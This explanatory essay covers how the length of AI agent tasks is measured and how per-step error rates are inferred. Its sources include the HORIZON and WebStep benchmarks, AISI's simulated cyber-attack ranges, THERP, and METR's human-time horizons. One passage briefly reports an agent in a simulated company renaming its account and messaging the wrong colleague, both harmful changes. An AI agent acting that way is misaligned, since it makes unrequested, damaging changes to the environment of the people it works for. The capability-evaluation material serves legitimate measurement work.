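One way around these problems is to count the actions a task requires instead of the actions an agent takes. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon as the number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. In their example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions: search, filter by price, sort by rating, and so on up to the checkout. The intrinsic horizon is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them.

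Their benchmark, HORIZON, makes tasks longer in two controlled ways. Extension by depth inserts steps that no policy can skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filters in a database query. Extension by breadth joins separate tasks into one, so that

required length = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_s + ε

where H₁ to H_s are the required lengths of the s separate tasks. The term ε covers the extra actions needed to switch between tasks and check that one hasn't disturbed another, such as making sure that stacking some cubes didn't knock over a cylinder. Under the multiplicative model with a constant error rate per action, joining two equally long tasks should square the success rate, or lower it slightly further if ε isn't zero.

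The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In the robot domain, success fell much faster than the model predicts.

| Robot tasks | Shortest | Second level | Third level | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 variants | 92.6% | 40.7% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 | 96.3% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 3.7% |

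A constant error rate could explain the first drop only if the second-level tasks were about 12 times as long as the shortest ones, based on the GPT-5 results, or 36 times as long, based on the Claude results. Both figures are very rough because the starting success rates seem to rest on only one or two failures. But even if the true starting success rate were 80% for both models, the second-level tasks would have to be four to six times as long as the shortest ones.

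The robot agent's design is a likely explanation. The model received the positions of the cubes and wrote its whole plan before a simulator carried it out, using four commands: return to the starting position, move a gripper, close it and open it. Because the model never saw the result of one action before choosing the next, it could not correct mistakes. The web agent saw the page again after every action. Each of the robot agent's actions therefore left far less room for error than each of the web agent's.

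Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest in their introduction that robot agents may break down after a handful of actions while web agents cope with similar numbers. Their results support this only indirectly, because they plot success against the number of subtasks joined together, not the number of actions. By that measure, web agents also broke down after very few subtasks were added, while operating-system and database agents could handle more. This can be consistent with the suggestion in the introduction if a web subtask takes many more actions than a robot subtask. Either way, an error rate per action fitted in one domain would be a poor predictor in another.

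The researchers' choice of starting tasks may also exaggerate the first drop in some domains. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. A task that the model solves four times out of five would usually pass this test, so the unextended tasks look somewhat easier than they are.

Using the definition of intrinsic horizon also requires someone to find the optimal policy. Wang, Bai and colleagues mention expert demonstrations, solvers and formal task specifications, but solvers exist for the Tower of Hanoi and not for shopping. The minimum number of actions also depends on what the policy is allowed to know at the start. For example, a customer who already knows which headphones to buy can search for them by name, skip the filtering and sorting, and finish in fewer than eight actions.

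In programming, an agent can take many more actions than a policy that already knew the answer would need. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. One of these bugs needs a one-line change, so a policy that knew the answer could fix it with a single edit. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, only one of which edited the program. The others included reading the code, reproducing the bug and checking the repair. GPT-4 took 36 actions and failed.

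All 19 agents failed to fix twelve other bugs, although the known fix for each changes at most eight lines in one file. The known fix for one of these bugs is three lines long, but the best agent took 61 steps and edited four files, all in the wrong part of the program. The hard part was deciding where to edit, which takes no actions under an optimal policy.

A more realistic minimum would include the investigation that a competent programmer needs, but how much they need is a matter of judgement. Researchers can establish an upper bound on the minimum, because any successful run proves that the task can be done in that many actions. A task that nobody has solved has no such bound. *AgentLens* (2026) builds its reference paths for coding tasks from several passing solutions. *OSWorld-Human* ruled out scripts for most applications because typical users don't write them, so an agent that writes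 one could finish in fewer actions than the paper's "minimum".

### Why realised length misleads

Realised length is available for every run, but plotting success against it can be misleading. As Wang, Wen and colleagues point out with their example of 20 operations that become 80, a run is often long because something went wrong. They call a task long if its outcome depends on keeping track of information, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions, regardless of how many steps it takes. This is a reasonable description of what makes such tasks hard, but it doesn't give a value for n.

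Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task that requires 20 actions. It succeeds 60 times, always within 30 actions. In the other 40 runs, it keeps retrying until it reaches a limit of 50 actions. A regression of success on realised length would show a steep decline, from 100% success at up to 30 actions to 0% at 50, even though every run had the same required length. Raising the limit to 100 would move the failures to 100 actions and make the decline look much gentler.

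Step limits can also turn successes into failures by stopping a run that would have succeeded at action 60. If an agent gives up early on hard tasks, its failures will be short. Success can therefore correlate positively or negatively with realised length, depending on how runs end.

Failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones, depending on how the runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* found that failed coding runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção confirmed this for all 19 of their agents, with differences of 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same bug, successful runs were longer. On the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

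The first comparison mixes easy bugs with hard ones, and hard bugs lead to both longer runs and more failures. The second holds the bug constant but mixes weak agents with strong ones. The more successful agents in these data waited longer before their first edit and spent a larger share of their steps on testing. Isolating the effect of length would require running the same agent on the same bug many times, but the data contain only one run of each agent-bug pair.

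*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on four sets of tasks and found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of the sets.

| Tasks | Average steps in successful runs | Average steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several lookups) | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA (harder research questions) | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| τ²-Bench (long service conversations) | 12.6 | 15.8 |
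| BFCL (tool use over several turns) | 11.5 | 9.6 |

They attribute the exception to the BFCL harness, which ends a round of interaction as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool. The sign of the relationship may therefore depend on this detail of the software that runs the test.

Many of the extra steps in failed runs are repetitions. When Abhyankar and colleagues asked GTA1 to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome, it spent 72 of its 100 steps in loops. In the longest loop, the planning model correctly selected the list of search engines to click, but the model that locates things on the screen kept pointing to the tab bar. Across GTA1's failed runs of more than 50 steps, such loops took up 66% of the steps. In one of the web runs in HORIZON, the agent had already read the order total it was supposed to report, but it kept navigating to the video games page until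 it reached its limit of 60 steps.

Failed tasks can also inflate measures of surplus steps. Abhyankar and colleagues state that leading desktop agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They divided the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its two efficiency scores, 15.6% for single actions and 9.6% for grouped actions. But those scores also penalize steps spent on failed tasks. If that agent's failed runs used half of its 50-step budget on average, its successful runs needed only about a third more steps than the students' single-action routes.

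*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) counts surplus steps only on tasks that a web agent completed. On those tasks, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while other agents took about as many. For Operator and two other agents, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

Even with a perfect count of actions, dividing failures by actions can give the wrong error rate, because most of a failed run may come after the decisive mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify where each fault began. The median was 18% of the way through the run. In a run of 80 actions, that is around action 14, so counting only the actions up to the fault raises the error rate from 1.3% (1 in 80) to 7% (1 in 14). The higher figure is closer to a hazard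 rate because it leaves out actions the agents took after the run had gone wrong. However, calculating it requires someone to decide which action was the mistake. In 37 of the 88 runs where a human had labeled the decisive step, Claude placed the fault's origin earlier. The two labels mark slightly different things, so they needn't match, but they would give different hazard rates.

### Calling an action right or wrong

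Logs automatically record some signs of error, such as the 28 syntax errors from GPT-4's 36 actions on the one-line bug. But an error message doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the same bug before repairing it, and a good script for reproducing a bug makes the program fail on purpose. A lack of error messages doesn't show that a repair is correct either. On the twelve bugs that nobody fixed, the best agents wrote repairs that ran and passed the agents' own tests.

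Fan and colleagues therefore had people judge all 8,509 actions in their 1,000 runs. Annotators labelled an action correct if it advanced the task, and incorrect if, for example, the agent misread a result, broke a rule or repeated a failed action without changing its approach. They labelled an action neutral if it was reasonable but had little effect, such as opening a valid web address that turned out to be unavailable. This way, agents aren't penalised for exploring when they can't know in advance what will work.

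Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the actions, then settled the rest by discussion. That is good agreement for a difficult judgement, but annotators who disagree about one action in nine can't reliably tell an agent that fails 1% of its actions from one that fails 2%. The annotators had also seen labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions, it agreed with the original labels on 84% of actions.

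Exploratory actions are hard to label because their value often depends on what happens later. A search may look pointless until the agent uses the result ten actions later, and one that looks sensible may turn out to have retrieved information the agent already had. Because the label depends on the whole run as much as on the action, it is awkward to treat it as the outcome of one independent step.

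How actions after a mistake are counted affects the error rate even more. Fan and colleagues count every action that depends on a mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Their averages imply that about 52% of actions on GAIA were incorrect, or 62% if neutral actions count as errors. Counting only the first mistake in each of the 250 GAIA runs would give a rate of at most about 15%. In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues could exclude inherited errors by checking each total against the previous one, but open-ended tasks usually have no formula for the correct action after a mistake.

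The error rate for the run in the simulated software company, where the agent renamed its account and then messaged the wrong colleague, depends on what counts as a step and what counts as an error. If only those two actions were wrong, the rate is 2 in 98, or 2%. If the 81 turns the agent then spent waiting were also wrong, the rate is 85%. The rate per change to the outside world is 100%, because the agent made only two such changes and both were harmful.

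An incorrect action in this sense does not necessarily make the task fail, unlike an error in the multiplicative model. Successful runs also contained incorrect actions, from 3.8% of the total on BFCL to 14% on HotpotQA. An agent can even raise its share of correct actions by giving up early. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models but had a relatively high share of correct actions, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

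Labelling by hand is too slow for most evaluations, so Fan and colleagues tested whether 20 language models could do it. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of actions. In 65.8% of runs, it located the first mistake or correctly indicated that there was none. The models they examined most closely labelled too many actions as correct and did worst on neutral ones.

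## Counting subgoals in a 32-step cyber range

Subgoals are easier to score than actions, provided someone has listed them in advance. It is usually clear whether an agent has reached a particular state, but people can disagree about whether a click was a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has listed the subgoals of a simulated network exercise called The Last Ones. AISI also estimates how many hours the exercise would take a human and caps the tokens an agent may use, so the task's length can be given in subgoals, human hours or tokens.

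### Three lengths for one exercise

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, describes its 32-step attack, which runs from reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. The paper estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

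The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later worked with AISI on another evaluation. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that experts build such ranges by arranging weaknesses in a sequential chain. A step is therefore a subgoal on a route the designers planned.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models learned whether they had completed the whole task but received no signal of partial progress. The paper calls the 32 steps "milestones", but in AISI's charts that word refers to a coarser grouping, with nine milestones according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An agent that completes 3 out of 10 runs has an implied error rate of 3.7% per step, 5.8% per human hour and 12.5% per milestone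 in AISI's charts.

Dividing the totals evenly gives 37.5 human minutes and 3.1 million tokens per step. But AISI's 20 hours is an estimate for the whole attack, and there is no reason to expect all 32 steps to take equally long. If half of the steps took 15 minutes and half took an hour, the total would still be 20 hours, but an agent that completed only the short steps would have done 50% of the task measured in steps and 20% measured in hours.

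### What the completion rate predicts

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the exercise, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. These two figures allow a test of the multiplicative model. If the agent must take the steps in order and succeeds at each with probability p, it completes at least k steps with probability p^k. The average number of steps completed is therefore

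p + p² + … + p^32 = p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p)

A completion rate of 30% gives p = 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, and the formula then predicts an average of 18.3 steps. The reported average of 22 steps instead gives p = 97.6%, which would mean completing 46% of runs. The estimated error rate per step for the same ten runs is therefore 3.7% or 2.4%, depending on which published figure is used.

The table repeats the first calculation for other models. An agent with no completed runs has an inferred p of zero, which gives no useful prediction.

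| Model | Runs completed | Average steps predicted from completions | Average steps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 18.3 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 12.1 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | – | 11 |
| Leading US models (July) | 6 and 7 of 10 | 25.8 | 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI report an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable US models. For the last row, we assume these are the two models with the best completion rates.

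In every row that allows a comparison, the agents got further than the constant-error-rate model predicts. The difference must come from the failed runs, since a completed run always has 32 steps. Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged 17.7 steps. With a constant error rate of 3.7% per step, they would be expected to average 12.4.

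Ten runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from this about one model. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to error rates from 8.1% down to 1.3% per step. Even if the constant error rate were exactly right, the failed runs would average 17.7 steps or more about 6% of the time. Comparisons between models are no more certain. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10. If the old and new versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and completed nine of their 20 runs between them, a gap of at least three runs would still occur 37% of the time.

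Still, the discrepancy goes the same way in all three comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance. Differences between runs wouldn't explain it, because if some runs went well throughout and others badly, the bad ones would tend to end early, and failed runs would average fewer steps than the model predicts.

A more likely explanation is that the later steps are harder. As an extreme case, an agent that always succeeds at 31 of the steps but succeeds 30% of the time at step 19 would complete 3 runs in 10 and average 22.2 steps. This fits Mythos Preview's results better than a constant error rate does.

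There is some sign of such a barrier for weaker models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, made about the same average progress as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. But AISI points out that these curves can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A missing skill would make the barrier a property of the step, whereas a model that can't sustain a long plan might have stalled around the same point whatever the step was.

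The other explanation is that a run doesn't end at the first mistake. The range has no defenders, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so an agent that fails at a step can try again until its tokens run out. In that case p is closer to the chance of eventually getting a step right within the token budget than to the chance of getting it right on a single try, so it depends on the size of the budget.

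### What larger budgets changed

The inferred success rate per step depends strongly on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The inferred rate would therefore be zero at 20 million tokens, even though agents with smaller budgets completed many steps. For Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, it would be 96.3%.

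In April, AISI found that models kept making progress as the token budget grew, and expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens. AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each up to 10 million tokens but only five times each up to 100 million, so a change in their averages around 10 million could partly reflect which runs are included.

McFadyen and colleagues examined five runs from each of five models and found that three models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. They count a curve as level if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the second half of the budget, from 50 to 100 million tokens. This is a strict test with five runs of 32 steps, because one extra step in one run raises the average by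 0.6 percentage points, or 2.1 points per tenfold increase. A level curve therefore means that none of the five runs gained a step in that half. For Mythos Preview, this may be partly because some runs had already finished.

Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task. Tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. AISI's illustration, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, suggests much steeper growth, since even an exponent of 1.0 gives only a sixtyfold increase from a minute to an hour.

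A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which also affects lengths measured in human time. AISI estimates time horizons from a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, because it had only two ranges. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 human hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the longest task in the set was still the 12-hour one that AISI mentioned in May.

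Runs with the same token budget can differ greatly in cost. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Subgoals without a planned route

The 32 steps can be listed because someone planted a route through the network. AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, so it has no planned steps to count. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results in time, tokens and cost instead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. These are hours of machine time and can't be compared with the 20 human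 hours for The Last Ones. A configuration error also let the models bypass machines that AISI had expected them to get through first, so even a list of expected stages would have given the wrong count of what they had to do.

One can also define subgoals by changes in the state of the task, rather than by points on a route. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use websites. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated sites. Behind each site, a program keeps a structured record of where the agent is and what it has learned about the items on offer. Every click passes through this program, which logs only the changes that matter, such as opening a product's page or placing an order. The paper calls these semantic steps. Clicking on a search box, typing and pressing a button may together make one semantic step.

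The program is deterministic and its state is fully known, so it can also compute a shortest solution to each task. This gives the minimum number of semantic steps each task requires, which is rarely available for real websites.

Three small agents completed almost the same share of tasks. The benchmark separates exploration (finding the right item) from execution (completing the task once the agent has found the item).

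| Agent | Tasks completed | Exploration | Execution | Screen actions per task | Semantic steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 31.4% | 43.6% | 55.7% | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 31.9% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 28.3 | 10.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.3% | 50.6% | 35.0 | 14.0 |

UI-TARS found the right item more often but was worse at finishing, so it would benefit most from a different kind of improvement than the other two. But the gaps are modest, and Fara and GUI-Owl are indistinguishable on both measures, although GUI-Owl took 50% more screen actions than Fara. The number of screen actions per semantic step also depends on the agent. It ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 in the table and was 2.0 for OpenAI's much stronger agent, which completed 82.2% of the tasks.

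Even with only two subgoals, the multiplicative model does not hold exactly. Fara's exploration and execution rates multiply to 24.3%, but it completed 31.4% of tasks, and the other two agents show the same kind of gap. Execution is defined as the success rate among runs where exploration succeeded, so the product would equal the completion rate if every completed task had passed exploration. But exploration counts as successful only if the last item page the agent opened before acting was the right one. An agent that orders the right product straight from a list of results, or looks at another product in between, fails exploration but can still complete the task. If such runs account for the whole gap, nearly a quarter of Fara's successes came without passing the first subgoal.

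The state record can also help locate the decisive mistake, which a human or a language model would otherwise have to judge. Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs on the same task and looked for the last state that both had visited. For most agents, the most common first wrong move after that state was opening the wrong item's page. This method takes less work than labelling by hand and is more consistent, but it can place the mistake too early. Two runs may diverge at a harmless choice, such as which of two filters to apply first, and the failed run may go wrong only later.

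Agents tended to find the right item less often when the shortest solution took more semantic steps, but the number of decoys also affected them, so length in semantic steps was not a complete measure of difficulty either. Decoys are items that look right in a list and differ from the right item only in a detail on their own page. OpenAI's agent coped with them much better than the others did.

### Subtasks in human reliability analysis

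Safety analysts at nuclear power plants multiplied success rates over subtasks long before AI agents existed. The standard early method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst divides an operator's job into subtasks, such as reading a gauge or setting a switch, and looks up an error probability for each in the handbook. After adjusting for conditions such as stress, the analyst combines these into a single probability for the whole job.

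Swain and Guttmann did not assume that subtasks were independent. They defined five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, with a formula for each. For moderate dependence, if N is the ordinary probability of failing the second subtask, the probability of failing it after failing the first is

(1 + 6N)/7

Suppose one operator forgets to close a valve 1% of the time, and a second operator who checks the valve misses the problem 1% of the time. If the two errors were independent, both operators would fail once in 10,000 cases. With moderate dependence, the second operator's error probability rises to 1.06/7, or 15.1%, after the first has failed, so both fail about 15 times in 10,000. The analyst has to choose the level of dependence, usually based on factors such as whether the same person does both subtasks and how close together the subtasks are.

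Ronald Boring and others later showed that the calculated error probability depends on how finely the analyst divides the job. For example, if two analysts both find an error probability of 1% for each action, the one who divides the job into three actions gets 3.0% for the whole job, and the one who divides it into six gets 5.9%. Correcting for dependence between actions doesn't remove the difference. The handbook applies the same weighting when one success follows another, and with moderate dependence the two analysts get 2.7% and 5.2%.

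The 3.7% failure rate per step for The Last Ones avoids this problem only because it comes from the success rate on the whole exercise. Someone who applied it to a 64-step list of the same route would predict a 9% completion rate instead of 30%.

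## Counting human minutes in METR's task suite

Timing a person on a whole task avoids the question of how finely to divide it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) based METR's time horizons on these human times. They found that the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

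METR chose human time because ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to compare GPT-2 with a model released six years later. Human time puts a three-second question (which of four files is a shell script?) on the same scale as an eight-hour job speeding up a trading simulation. People outside the field know what an hour of work is, and testers can determine a task's length before any agent attempts it.

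A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the results, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't add up the time for unrelated work, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

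### How METR times a task

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections, each with its own way of setting the time.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff, timed with a special web app |
| HCAST (software, machine learning and security tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Paid contractors for 76 tasks, researchers' estimates for 21 |
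| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 7 | 8 hours each | Fixed at 8 hours |

The contractors are skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time and set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

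The measured time includes different activities at different task lengths. The web app starts its clock after the person has read the general instructions, because the usual set-up would add several seconds or more to a two-second task. On contractors' tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found from recordings that people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

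Contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR uses only the successful attempts to calculate how long tasks take. Kwa and colleagues reasonably justify this on the grounds that many people failed because they lacked the expertise or got bored, and that the payment scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to a task with better prospects. But if one person finishes in two hours and two others give up after five, the recorded length is two hours. Leaving out failures therefore tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

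If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after asking an expert. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31.

### Whose minutes

The contractors lack the background that an employee would bring to each task. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors on real issues from one of METR's repositories. On the four issues with both timings, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower, and one produced a solution that needed changes before METR could use it.

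Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a time horizon may correspond better to the work of somebody new to a project. That seems right, but contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the agents knew them but had trouble with the larger codebase. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. No agent completed it in about 30 runs.

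Changing whose minutes are counted changes the error rate as much as changing the unit would. If an agent completes half of the tasks that take a contractor an hour, and its hazard is constant, it has a 1.1% chance of failing in each contractor minute. If a maintainer is 5 times as fast as the contractor, the agent's chance of failing is 5.6% per maintainer minute. If the maintainer is 18 times as fast, it is 19%.

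Averaging the times also requires choosing a type of mean. If two people take 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 75. METR (2026) says in a January note on the method's limitations that arithmetic means would be about 25% higher across the suite. METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better and because human times are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve.

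### The fitted curve

For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

success = logistic(b(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as

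odds of success = (h/t)^b

If b is 1, a task twice as long halves the odds of success. If b is 0.6, it divides them by about 1.5. The 80% horizon is where the odds are 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes imply that b is almost exactly 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its b is about 0.6.

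Part of that flatness comes from the formula used to fit the curve. It predicts almost certain success on tasks that are very short compared with h, so a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this in March by replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This almost doubled the model's 80% horizon but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. In the same month, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

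Human time predicts success well over the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and regressed it on the logarithm of human time, which explained about 80% of the variation between tasks (R² of about 0.8). The fit is good partly because the tasks vary so widely in length. Knowing that a task takes five hours rather than five seconds helps a lot in predicting success, but knowing that it takes two hours rather than one may help little. Averaging over models also improves the fit by smoothing out differences in which tasks each model fails.

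The tracker shows how much GPT-5's success varied among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks at that length, and much less the chance of failure on any one of them.

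In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on tasks longer than those the strongest models complete half the time.

### Minutes as a count of subtasks

METR's curve shows how success falls as human time increases but doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is Ord's constant-hazard model, in which human minutes stand in for the number of small subtasks the agent must get through. Under this model, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon.

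A constant hazard rate would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Ord fitted the constant-hazard curve by eye to METR's plots for six agents and judged that it fit roughly as well overall as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that agents fail on long tasks because those tasks have more subtasks, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He limited the claim to METR's suite.

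GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks are hard to reconcile with a literal half-life, since chance didn't decide the outcome on two thirds of them. The tasks METR selects also fit a half-life poorly. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, and its typical long task is to debug a complex system where each repair exposes a new problem. The later parts of such a task can depend heavily on the earlier ones.

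Ord noticed that people didn't follow the constant-hazard curve. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of about 0.4%. Ord gives 6.25%, which is the prediction for 6 hours, so the discrepancy is much larger than he thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

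A Weibull analysis by Hamilton (2026) led Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord reports a shape parameter of around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people, so the hazard falls faster for people. A shape of 0.37 would give people a 22% success rate at 12 hours, in line with the contractors' results.

A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so Ord didn't rely on the better fit alone. He was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. The shape had changed little as models improved, and almost all the progress came from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard by the same factor at every length. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had much the same estimated shape as other models, because its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon should have given it a lower one.

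The unit could also explain a falling hazard per human minute, if longer tasks require fewer actions per minute. METR's curve implies a falling hazard too if one reads it as a survival curve. With b equal to 1, the hazard is 1/(h + t), so it falls to half its starting value by the 50% horizon.

The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, b = 1 |
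|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Length at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The last two curves are close together over the range where METR has most of its data, and Hamilton found that METR's fits slightly better. At 99%, however, Ord finds that the fitted curves differ by a factor of about 20 and concludes that nobody knows these horizons. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contains.

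### Errors in the timings

All of these fits treat the human time as exact. In March, METR estimated how far off the times are, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that were first estimated and later timed. About 80% of single timings are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. A task that METR estimates at 8 hours might therefore take 2 hours or 32. Averaging several timings reduces the error. In METR's noise model, 80% of averages of four timings are within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

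The factor of 4 may be too low for the longest tasks, where it matters most. METR could check estimates only on tasks that somebody later completed, and most of the longest tasks have no successful timed attempt.

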